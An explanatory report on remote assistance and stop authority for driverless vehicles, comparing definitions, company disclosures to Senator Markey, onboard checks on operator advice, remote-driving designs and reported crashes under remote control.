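# Remote assistance and stop authority for autonomous vehicles: who decides when the remote operator and the onboard system disagree

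## How people help driverless cars from afar, and how disagreements arise

Remote assistance is the help that people in distant control rooms give to cars and trucks with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), consisting of onboard hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, weather and speeds for which engineers built the system. The vehicles still encounter situations that the software cannot resolve, such as a strange row of cones or a police officer's hand signals, so the companies that run them keep staff on call to help.

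A remote operator is any person outside the vehicle who can influence its movement over a wireless link. Some remote operators only answer questions, while others approve manoeuvres, order stops or take the controls. The operator and the software work from different information, so they can reach opposite conclusions. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which one controls whether the vehicle moves or stops.

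Remote assistance is widespread and poorly documented. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) about their remote staff. His office's resulting report describes these workers as still necessary to get the vehicles through difficult situations. None of the seven disclosed how often their staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so outsiders cannot work out how often operator and software disagree. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has published a few figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. These agents respond to requests from the onboard software and do not watch cars continuously.

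### One request from start to finish

Suppose a car comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern that might close a lane or only shift it. The onboard software detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they close, so it slows or stops the car and sends the control room a question and video.

Companies differ on whether the car must stop before it asks for help. The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2023), recommends that when a situation is beyond the system's abilities, the ADS first bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state), after which the vehicle can request help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a looser process, in which the software keeps evaluating the scene while the request is open, and the scene may clear up before anyone replies. Waymo claims that its software resolves the vast majority of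 such situations without help.

An agent who takes the request sees live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional graphic of what the software has detected around the car. By comparing the two, the agent can spot an object that appears in only one of them. The agent can also rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. In the cone example, the agent confirms which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent may request a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, propose a path for the software to evaluate.

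The reply then has to be converted into a form the software can use. Equipment at both ends encodes and decodes the traffic, and a mouse click on a map may turn into a string of waypoints before it reaches the car. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on vehicles that stop and cannot recover by themselves, treats this translation as a safety problem in its own right and calls for formally structured guidance that vehicles can interpret without ambiguity. Otherwise, a car can accept an instruction but interpret it differently from what the operator meant. The transmission also takes a fraction of a second each way, during which the street changes.

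Finally, Waymo's software checks the agent's input against its own current data and may stop the car despite that input. The car may then resume by itself, or a roadside crew may have to retrieve it by hand.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) sets out the sequence more formally, in a diagram of every state a vehicle can be in and every step between those states. The vehicle normally drives unmonitored. A remote operator joins when the software requests it or when a fleet manager, who oversees the whole fleet, notices something odd. From then on, either the operator or the ADS can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, a movement such as pulling over by which the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition.

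Once the vehicle has stopped, there are three ways on:

- The operator releases it to continue along the path that the ADS has calculated.
- The operator enters an alternative manoeuvre, if the ADS has found no valid path.
- The operator deactivates the ADS, for example after a crash or a technical defect.

If an alternative manoeuvre fails because the network is poor or a software function is missing, the vehicle stays where it is.

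Waymo's cars, by contrast, can set off again after some stops without a human release. Both designs are called "assistance", although they differ in who holds authority. The diagram by Wolf and colleagues is also a proposal, based on the literature and discussions among experts, and they acknowledge that it still needs tests in real operation.

### Where the human input enters the software

The usual definitions come from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines the dynamic driving task as the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. Choosing a destination is not part of it. Remote driving means performing some or all of this task in real time from outside the driver's seat, and a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated driving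 system (ADS) on steering and speed. Remote assistance is information or advice that a remote person gives to a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, "in order to facilitate trip continuation". The ADS continues to perform the whole driving task while it receives this help.

In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

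These definitions leave some cases unclear, such as whether a person who draws a path on a screen is advising or driving. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) divide the vehicle's software into three stages and classify these cases by the stage that processes what the person sends.

*Sense* turns raw camera and laser data into a model of the surroundings. It locates the vehicle on a map, identifies objects and predicts where they will move.

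*Plan* turns the model into an intended movement. One module picks an action such as waiting or overtaking, another generates a collision-free path for it, and a third sets the speed along that path.

*Act* carries the movement out through the steering, throttle and brakes.

Human input is remote assistance if the vehicle processes it only at Sense or Plan, and remote driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators at Act. In the bag example, "that is a bag" enters at Sense, "go round it on the left" enters at Plan, and a steering angle enters at Act.

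The operator's equipment does not determine whether they are assisting or driving. If an operator turns a steering wheel in the control room to show that the car should go round an object, and the software uses this only as a hint about the object, the operator is assisting rather than driving.

This test is more useful than the older definitions for deciding who has authority, because it shows what the vehicle can still do with an instruction after receiving it. Shi and colleagues note that in remote assistance, the vehicle's system can still verify or override the operator's contribution to planning, or replan. At the Act stage, no later planning step can catch a mistake, although a manufacturer can fit a separate onboard controller that blocks steering inputs likely to cause a collision.

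They also warn that an assistant may tell the vehicle that an area is drivable although the software had detected an object there. The software may then ignore the object, and the vehicle may be moving outside its ODD, where it cannot reliably avoid collisions. The onboard check is therefore least dependable when the human has just corrected the data it relies on. They regard continuous human monitoring as mandatory in such cases.

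Waymo says its software is "in control of the vehicle at all times". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) disputes a similar line in the company's help pages, arguing that a car that calls a person for help is not really in autonomous mode. Part of this disagreement is about terminology. J3016 strongly discourages the unqualified use of "control" because the word has too many technical and legal meanings, and it prefers "cooperative" to "autonomous" for a system that depends on outside parties for important functions. Waymo can therefore be right that the ADS performs the driving task throughout, and Koopman can also be right that the car is not managing alone. Neither point settles who should prevail when the remote operator and the ADS disagree.

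### An order to stop is not advice

J3016 defines remote assistance as help that allows a trip to continue, so a remote order to stop falls outside the definition. The British standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) more explicitly excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. A stop order does not fit comfortably under remote driving either, because an operator who presses a button and lets the ADS find a place to pull over is not driving the vehicle.

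Wolf and colleagues fill the gap with a category called remote intervention. It covers remote acts that override the ADS without driving the vehicle: releasing it to move, bringing it to a safe halt, deactivating it, sounding the horn, or switching on the lights. They group remote intervention with remote driving as "remote control" because both give a person a safety-critical role.

The terminology is not yet settled. Shi and colleagues, including Wolf, mention the separate category in their literature review but do not adopt it. They list an operator's deactivation of a defective vehicle as an example of remote assistance, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because that definition also refers to helping a trip continue.

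If a stop order counts as assistance and enters at Plan, the ADS may in principle verify, replan or override it like any other suggestion, but if it counts as an intervention, the ADS must obey it. Wolf and colleagues describe two kinds of stop. In the ordinary one, the operator triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre and the ADS carries it out, which they assume it always does safely. For cases where that assumption fails, they see a need for an emergency stop that overrides the ADS and halts the vehicle immediately.

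J3016 partly covers the ordinary stop. A Level 4 system drives and performs its own fallback within its ODD, without expecting a person to step in. It moves to a minimal risk condition when a user requests it, and remote assistants and dispatchers count as users. But the system may delay disengaging when a user asks it to. For instance, a car in a tight curve may keep steering briefly before a human driver takes over. The standard classifies systems and imposes no requirements, so it does not oblige any company to give its remote staff a stop button.

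### How much authority each input carries

The remote inputs form a rough order, from those that the ADS can most freely disregard to those that replace it.

| Remote input | Example | Where it enters | What the ADS can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | "The cones close the left lane" | Sense | Weigh the answer against its own data and act otherwise |
| Approval of a proposed plan | The operator clears the car to pass a parked van on a path that the ADS has calculated | Plan | Change or abandon the manoeuvre |
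| Drawn path | The operator marks a route round roadworks | Plan | Verify the path, replan it or reject it |
| Stop or deactivation | The operator orders the car to pull over, or halts it at once | Plan for a pull-over, Act for an emergency stop | Choose how and where to pull over, or nothing |
| Direct control | The operator steers and brakes in real time | Act | Nothing, apart from any collision limits that the maker has added |

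Approval ranks below a drawn path because the operator only permits a manoeuvre that the ADS has already found feasible, whereas in drawing a path the operator proposes the manoeuvre. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, a remote agent called the emergency services after a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, and later gave the car directions to move to the curb. Such directions belong near the middle of the table.

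A stop order overrides more of the onboard system's decisions than a drawn path does, but it is much narrower because it can only stop the car.

The order describes formal authority, which may not match practical influence. If a car is stopped only until a remote operator answers one question, a one-word reply can set it moving as surely as a command would.

### Four ways to disagree

A car may stay stopped after a remote operator clears it to go. For example, the operator may see a flat sheet of cardboard on camera and clear the car to drive over it, but the car doesn't move because its laser sensor still detects a solid shape.

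This power to refuse a remote instruction that the ADS judges unsafe is an onboard veto. Waymo describes its system as able to "use or reject" an agent's advice. German law goes further by requiring the check. According to Shi and colleagues, the vehicle must verify a manoeuvre that its remote supervisor has released or suggested, and can refuse it if it might endanger someone. If the operator was right about the cardboard, the veto delays the vehicle and blocks a lane, but it may have prevented a crash if the operator was wrong.

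*The operator orders a stop, but the vehicle would continue.* An operator guiding a car past roadworks notices a fire hose lying across the next junction and tells the car to stop. The software has classified the junction as clear and would drive on.

The operator needs stop authority here, the power to halt the vehicle without another party's consent, and also needs to be watching. At a company whose agents join only on request, an agent is unlikely to notice such a hazard unless the car has already asked about something else. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a fleet manager could also press the stop button, but they doubt that someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about any one vehicle to do so. Stopping in the wrong place is also dangerous.

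A remote agent can give the vehicle a wrong answer. In Austin in January 2026, a car stopped for a bus and asked a remote agent whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

In such an exchange, the operator's answer resolves the software's uncertainty, so a rule for settling open disagreements would never apply, even if the answer is wrong. Only a check that keeps comparing the answer with new sensor data could reveal the error and raise a disagreement in time.

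*The link fails mid-instruction.* An operator draws a path that takes a truck into the oncoming lane to get round a fallen tree. The connection drops when the truck is halfway round.

Shi and colleagues say that the vehicle's own safety concept may include a safe and comfortable stop after a lost connection. In this example, though, the vehicle must either stop in the path of oncoming traffic or finish a manoeuvre that nobody is monitoring any longer. If the operator had been driving directly, the truck would have lost its driver. Either way, the designers must decide in advance whether a permission expires when the connection is lost, and the ADS has to apply that decision without the operator's help.

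### Three views

One view is that the onboard system should make the final decision because it has the most recent sensor data and no transmission delay. Remote operators would advise it, and it would accept or refuse their advice. The opposing view is that a remote operator must be able to take over, because software that has misread a street will also misjudge the instruction that would correct it. A third view is that either side may stop the vehicle on its own, but both must agree before it moves again.

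## The view that the onboard system should have the last word

Six of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned say the ADS should decide what the vehicle does, whatever a remote operator advises. On February 3, 2026, he sent each company 14 questions about its remote staff, such as what they may do, where they work and how long signals take to reach them. Aurora and Waymo answered two weeks later, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox on March 3, and Tesla on March 26.

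Although no question covered whether the software may refuse an instruction, all six companies raised the point as a reassurance. Their letters describe how they intend their systems to work, and none gives a figure for how often the software refuses advice.

### What the companies told the senator

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its remote staff to giving information and advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the truck follows a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". The other five take similar positions.

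| Company | What its remote staff may do | What the ADS may do with their input |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Act on it only when it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path or, in limited circumstances, direct a stop | Decline to carry out a manoeuvre if it detects a safety risk |
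| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Override input that could create a safety risk |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Reject a suggestion, or wait before following it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decide whether and how to follow the guidance |

The onboard system's ability to delay a suggested move may matter as much as its ability to refuse one. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, the software and the remote agent differ only about when to take a suggested route. The car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the route. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

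Only Motional describes a stop that a remote agent can order. According to its letter, when a car meets an unusual road condition or an emergency scene, the agent can direct it to stop while the agent assesses the situation. The ADS carries out the stop and remains responsible for doing so safely. Motional does not explain whether the ADS could refuse the order.

The other five do not mention a remote stop, though they may have one. May Mobility comes closest to ruling one out, since its agents cannot override the vehicle or access the systems that control speed and braking. An agent might still be able to ask the ADS to pull over. Waymo says its car pulls over on its own after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms the crash.

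Waymo also disclosed a tool that is hard to reconcile with its position. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says that nobody has used the tool outside training. It does not say in its letter whether the ADS could refuse the movement. The tool counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test if the prompt bypasses the planner. Tesla, the seventh company, openly allows its staff to drive a car at low speed as a last resort.

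### Where the rule comes from

The common wording comes from a best practice that AVSC published in November 2023, which defines remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". Aurora, a member of the consortium, says it led the work on the definitions. According to Interiano, under the document remote assistants take no part in safety-critical functions, and the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

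AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes an example from the AVSC document in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who confirms that using the shoulder is acceptable but has no duty to notice a danger and intervene. The ADS then follows the markings round the works.

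The best practice also has no clear category for a remote order to stop, which SAE's definition of assistance leaves out. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the best practice's four kinds of remote contact with the vehicle or fleet: driving, monitoring, dispatching and assistance. A person who monitors vehicles might see the need for a stop, but the best practice treats monitoring as separate from assistance.

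AVSC appears not to have revised the 2023 text, but it has added a separate best practice on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). The 2023 text also has some international standing. A proposed revision of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which explains United Nations vehicle rules, refers to it and likewise assumes that the ADS performs the entire driving task while receiving support.

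In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the best practice. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors confirmed that the company's policies and practices conformed, and they considered whether the agents were assisting the vehicles or driving them. Waymo's summary of the audit mentions training and daily operations, but no test of how reliably the software rejects bad advice. The company says separately that it validates this function with every software release.

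### How the onboard check works

A remote operator's input changes the problem the planning software must solve. If the operator marks a lane as closed, the planner must find a path that avoids it. A waypoint gives the planner a position that the vehicle should pass through. An approval lifts a restriction, such as the rule against crossing a solid line, for one manoeuvre. In each case the planner still has to work out the path and speed, and it may fail to find a safe combination.

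Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Control and Guidance*, set out one such design in a patent application for Zoox. The application does not prove that Zoox's present cars work this way, but it gives the steps in more detail than any of the letters:

1. The control room's computer checks the connection, the vehicle's speed, its sensors and its fault reports. It can lock the operator out if, for example, the delay is too long or the vehicle is moving faster than 15 mph.
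2. The operator places a waypoint on an overhead view of the scene, and can also set the direction in which the vehicle should face when it gets there.
3. The vehicle tests the waypoint. The point must lie on a drivable surface, and reaching it must not break the vehicle's safety rules or the special limits on movement under remote guidance.
4. If the waypoint passes, the planner computes a trajectory to it. As the vehicle moves, the software predicts the paths of other road users and responds to any that will come too close.
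5. The vehicle drives on without stopping if it has received and validated another waypoint. Otherwise it stops at the last valid one.

Under the final step, which is one way to handle a failed link, a permission lasts as far as the last point the vehicle has validated. That point may be in the oncoming lane. This is one reason to let the operator set the direction, because a car stopped parallel to the lane takes up less of it than one stopped at an angle.

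In collaborative path planning, the vehicle computes several routes and the operator chooses one, rather than devising a route with waypoints. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) presents a version for vehicles that cannot continue without leaving their ODD, for instance because an obstacle fills the lane.

The software first adds the nearby obstacles to its map. It then temporarily treats some forbidden areas as drivable, in a fixed order of preference: bus driveways, parking areas, sidewalks, off-road ground and, last, routes that cross a solid line. It searches this enlarged map for the cheapest routes, where the cost of going from map segment i to segment j is

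c(i, j) = w₁ · d(i, j) + w₂ / p(i)

Here d is the distance and p is the preference value of the segment. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how long a detour the vehicle will accept to stay off less suitable ground. Suppose the weights are 1 and 10. A 30-metre stretch of bus driveway with a preference value of 5 gives a total of 30 + 2 = 32. A 25-metre stretch of sidewalk with a value of 1 gives 25 + 10 = 35. The software ranks the bus driveway first because its total is lower, although it is longer.

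The vehicle usually offers no more than three routes, because a longer list can overwhelm the operator. A second planning stage turns each route into a path a car can physically follow. The operator sees the paths on a screen, with the exceptions each one needs, and picks one. The vehicle checks that the chosen path is valid before following it and can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre at any point.

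Under this arrangement, the operator decides whether to break a rule and is responsible for the legality of doing so, while the vehicle keeps full authority over driving and safety. But the vehicle also generates the options the operator chooses from. If its sensors register a cloud of steam as a solid object, it will offer no route through the steam, and the operator can choose only among the detours. Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the method in simulation, on fairly simple scenes, and had not yet studied how human operators perform with it.

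### What the check can and cannot test

The check is best suited to geometry and timing. The software can compare a proposed path with the objects it has detected, the edge of the road and the vehicle's turning circle. It can also discard an instruction that arrives too late. May Mobility, for example, blocks expired commands, and Zoox claims that its cars would not act on guidance that is outdated and conflicts with the actual scene.

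Traffic rules are harder because many requests for help concern a rule that the vehicle may need to break, so designers have to choose which rules a remote operator can lift. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, a car may stop and request help because the only way forward would cross a lane divider, but it will reject a path that goes over a curb or across a parking lot. The vehicle that Majstorović and Diermeyer describe would offer the operator a route through a parking area. One company's software could therefore reject a suggestion that another's would treat as routine, even if the sensors detected the same things.

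The check is weakest when an instruction depends on what a scene means. Suppose a police officer at a junction is waving pedestrians across, and a remote operator mistakenly tells the car that the officer is waving it through. The instruction passes every test of geometry and time, because the road ahead is clear for the moment, the path stays within the lane, and the message is only a second old. To catch the mistake, the software would have to interpret the gesture, which is the task it has just passed to the operator. The car might still brake when someone steps out, but by then it would be relying on collision avoidance alone.

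Waymo claims that its software will refuse unsafe *path suggestions*, and a check of this kind can plausibly do that. Zoox goes further, promising in its letter that the car would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". No onboard check can guarantee this when the software has misread the situation in the same way as the operator, or has no interpretation of its own. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts the assurances of all seven companies and cites the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

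### The reasons for onboard authority, and the objections

The first reason is that the vehicle has newer information than the operator. Transmission takes time, and the operator also needs time to study the scene and respond. Waymo puts the average time between a request and a reply at "a matter of seconds". A cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 15 metres in three seconds, so a path that was clear when the operator drew it may have someone in it when the car sets off. For this reason, Motional's cars check the scene again before they move.

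New information helps only if the software interprets it correctly, and the operator is involved because the software may not. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a situation the ADS cannot manage, which is the case SAE defines remote assistance for, could lead to unreasonable risk. Many of the facts operators supply also change slowly. For example, a road that was closed three seconds ago is almost certainly still closed.

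Waymo says that its software often requests context when it could confidently proceed without any, and that it never relies on remote agents to avoid collisions in real time. This is a good argument for letting the vehicle reject an instruction to drive into something its sensors have just detected, but a much weaker one for letting it override an operator's judgement about what a sign or a row of cones means, since that judgement seldom goes out of date in a few seconds.

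A driverless vehicle must also be safe when the connection fails. Aurora requires that a truck be no less safe if a remote specialist never replies. The truck would then, for example, pull off the freeway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also describe vehicles that can reach a safe state on their own. If a vehicle's safety never depends on the operator's reply, rejecting the operator's advice should not make it less safe.

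Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can always reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. The vehicle must also recognise that it is in difficulty. Koopman, who welcomed the AVSC document, told AutoVision News that the danger is a vehicle that should call for help but "is driving confused without realizing it". Such a vehicle would not stop or request help, and under the AVSC model no remote assistant is responsible for noticing the problem.

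A different problem appeared during a power failure in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but some of them asked remote agents to confirm that choice. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warns that such requests can exceed the capacity for remote assistance, and notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Each car may have been safe by its own standards even though the fleet obstructed the streets.

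Defenders of onboard authority can fairly reply that more remote control would not have helped, since it would have needed even more staff at the same moment. They have a good case that vehicles should depend on operators as little as possible. But a vehicle's ability to manage without an operator when the link is down does not justify letting it overrule an operator who is connected.

Another argument is security. Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so Interiano argues that neither the company's staff nor an outsider can drive one from a distance. Waymo similarly treats its vehicles' ability to refuse unsafe guidance as a defence against intruders.

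An intruder could still cause harm without being able to steer the car, however. A forged answer that a road is open would pass the onboard check as easily as an honest mistake, and someone who altered the onboard software could disable the check. The companies also rely on encryption and identity checks on anyone who connects. If those defences fail, the onboard check limits the damage, because forged advice should not be able to make a car hit an obstacle it has detected. The security argument therefore counts heavily against remote driving. It counts less against a remote stop, which gives an intruder no power to steer, although a false stop order sent to a whole fleet could paralyse a city's traffic.

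The remaining reason is that a vehicle should have one driver at a time. If an operator steers left round a truck while the software steers right, the combined result may be worse than either choice. Each may also leave a hazard for the other to handle. Nuro avoids this by making its software the only driver whenever the vehicle is in driverless mode. Motional says control never passes from the ADS to a person, so nobody has to take over a moving car without knowing what it was about to do.

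Koopman questions whether there is only one driver. He argues that someone who contributes a single additional input can be a driver, even without an accelerator. He sees a case for saying that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to Level 4. At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it.

The companies can answer that advice is not driving under SAE's definitions. Their rule prevents two parties from operating the steering and brakes at once, but the software and the operator still share a decision whenever the software drives on because of what the operator told it. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, describes operators' answers as judgement calls and argues that the remote assistant and the employer should be accountable for any harm to which they avoidably contributed.

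## The view that a remote person must be able to take over

A remote assistant whose answer leads a car into danger cannot brake the car to correct the mistake. Koopman argues that a computer driver that cannot handle a situation should hand full responsibility for driving to a qualified human, so that either the computer or the human is completely in charge at any moment. He expects that remote driving will often be infeasible, and in those cases he wants a safety driver in the vehicle. Others accept a remote driver in that role.

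The most defensible version of this view is that remote driving should be a last resort. The software keeps driving as long as it is working normally, and the operator takes the controls only after the vehicle has stopped and lesser forms of help have failed.

### Why advice may not be enough

An ADS often requests help because it has reached the limit of what it can handle. If it then checks the operator's reply with the same sensors and software that failed to resolve the scene, its refusal may add no information. For example, a car that has stopped for a nonexistent object will still detect that object after the operator tells it to continue, so repeating the advice will not help.

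Errors of this kind were common in older test data. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) drew on an analysis of reports to California's motor vehicle department from December 2020 to November 2021. The reports covered 2,629 disengagements, or occasions when the automated system stopped driving. Object detection caused 708 of them, more than any other cause. The paper classified about four in five disengagements as having causes that a remote operator could in principle resolve. The figures are too old to show how often today's vehicles fail, but they show that the most common failure was in the sensing that an onboard veto depends on.

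Software can also make a mistake without requesting remote help. Koopman cites the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco that struck a pedestrian, misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over with the person trapped underneath. The car alerted the control room but did not wait for a reply. Authority to take over would have helped only if the car had waited, or if someone had already been watching and could react within seconds.

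Some situations require a movement that the software never allows. A firefighter may want a car to back over a curb to clear a hydrant, but Motional's cars reject any path over a curb. A remote adviser can waive only the rules that the designers allow them to waive, while a person who can steer the car remotely can respond to a request that nobody foresaw.

Tesla's more practical reason, given in its March 26, 2026, letter to Senator Markey, is that a remote driver can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or company employee to reach it. A car stuck across a railway line could not safely wait for either. Waymo rejects remote driving, but it has an unused tool for moving a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph, which is meant to meet much the same need.

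Another argument is that a person who will answer for a car's movements should be able to control them. Koopman warns against making remote staff a "moral crumple zone", people whose main purpose is to take the blame when a computer fails. But a company can avoid that unfairness without giving its staff control of the car, by accepting responsibility for the result itself. Koopman's preferred rule would hold the manufacturer accountable even when its software accepts bad advice. The argument shows that the same party should have both power and responsibility, but not which party that should be.

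### How control passes to a Tesla operator and back

Tesla's remote operators are employees in Austin and Palo Alto who have held a US driver's licence for at least three years. They may drive a car only after exhausting every other available form of help. The letter implies the following sequence:

1. The ADS or a rider requests help. Tesla's software assigns the request to an operator, who identifies themselves with a hardware-based login.
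2. The operator tries the lesser tools, which include advice, a new waypoint, a system reboot and a short, slow nudge forwards or backwards.
3. If these fail, the operator seeks direct control. Before accepting commands, the system verifies the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle, and the ADS must grant access.
4. The operator drives at no more than 10 mph, with a limit on acceleration as well.
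5. The operator returns the driving task to the ADS.

Tesla is inconsistent about the third step. In one answer it allows a takeover at 2 mph or less, and in another only from a standstill.

It does not describe the fifth step. Brecht and colleagues treat a remote session as finished only when the operator has disconnected properly and no longer needs to monitor the car. By then, the ADS must have located itself, found a valid path and resumed driving. If the operator gives up control before the ADS has confirmed that it is driving, the car has no driver. Handing back control at a standstill makes that gap much less dangerous, and other professions use formal handover protocols to prevent it.

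Tesla's arrangement gives the operator less authority than the phrase "remote driving" suggests. Operators cannot connect to cars at will, so they cannot take over a car that is heading into danger without detecting it unless someone inside has called for help. The ADS can also refuse them access, and Tesla does not explain when it may do so. Refusing because the link is poor or the brakes are faulty would be sensible, since neither fact depends on understanding the street, but refusing because the software classifies something ahead as an obstacle would recreate the problem that remote driving is supposed to solve.

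Remote driving is also offered as a service without an ADS. Vay, a German company, has remote drivers bring empty rental cars to customers in Las Vegas, who then drive the cars themselves. No onboard planner can disagree with the remote driver, who also follows the trip from the start and knows how the car got where it is. A Tesla operator takes over partway through a situation that the software has already failed to handle. Services such as Vay's are therefore good evidence that people can drive on public roads over a wireless link, but weaker evidence that they can take over when the software fails.

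### When the car's protections contradict the driver

Onboard software can still protect a car that a person is driving remotely. Brecht and colleagues distinguish several forms of remote driving. Under *direct control*, the car carries out the operator's steering and speed commands. Under *shared control*, onboard software tests each command against safety objectives, such as avoiding a collision, and substitutes a safe command for any that fails. Under *trajectory guidance*, the operator defines an exact trajectory and the car follows it by itself.

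Shared control brings back a version of the onboard veto, because the car can override the operator's steering. If the operator steers towards a post they have not noticed, the car brakes or steers away and prevents a crash, but if it has detected a post that does not exist, it will block the operator just as it blocked its own planner.

To find out which arrangement suits which problem, Brecht and colleagues held a workshop in Munich with eight specialists from research and industry. They compared the three forms of remote driving with three forms of remote assistance: waypoints, collaborative path planning and *perception modification*, in which the operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings, for example by deleting a phantom object. The specialists ranked all six for each of five situations, with 1 as the best:

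| Situation | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoints | Collaborative planning | Perception modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object in a one-way street | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Roadworks missing from the map | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Double-parked car beside a solid centre line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
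| Left turn across busy traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Shared control came last for the phantom object but first overall, because the specialists thought it could resolve the widest range of problems. Perception modification was a quick remedy when the car had misread one fixed object, but half the specialists thought it could not solve the left turn, since no single error in the car's model was stopping the car.

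Brecht and colleagues recommend that the operator correct the car's perception or choose one of its routes when that is enough, and drive under shared control when it is not, when the scene keeps changing, or when the operator has to negotiate with other road users. They add that an operator driving under shared control must be able to correct or overrule the car's perception. This lets the operator dismiss a phantom object, but it also lets a mistaken operator dismiss a real one. The software cannot use its own data to tell the two cases apart, because in both it has detected an object that a human says is not there.

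A speed cap avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on interpreting the scene, so it can stay in force whether the remote driver or the onboard system is right about the object. Automatic braking offers more protection than a cap when the sensors are correct, but it hinders the remote driver when they are wrong. If designers let the remote driver override the braking, they have a strong reason to keep the car at walking pace.

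The study surveyed expert opinion. Participants watched simulator recordings and rated each arrangement on a five-point scale, but did not drive. Several worked for companies that sell teleoperation. The preference for shared control has some support from earlier experiments that the paper reviews, in which shared control reduced collisions compared with direct control.

The specialists favoured direct and shared control for the left turn, but they also ranked them as the two arrangements most vulnerable to an unstable network. An interruption during the turn could leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic. Tesla's 10 mph limit reduces the force of a crash, but it would also keep a car in the junction for longer. Tesla's rules therefore suit recovering stranded cars better than driving in the busy, changing scenes where the specialists thought remote driving most useful.

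Tesla does not tell the senator whether automatic braking stays active during remote driving, or which side prevails if it does.

### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, of five crashes that happened with a remote driver in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds the two from August 2026.

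| Date and place | Before the takeover | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The car had stopped and its safety monitor wanted help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
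| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Not stated | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

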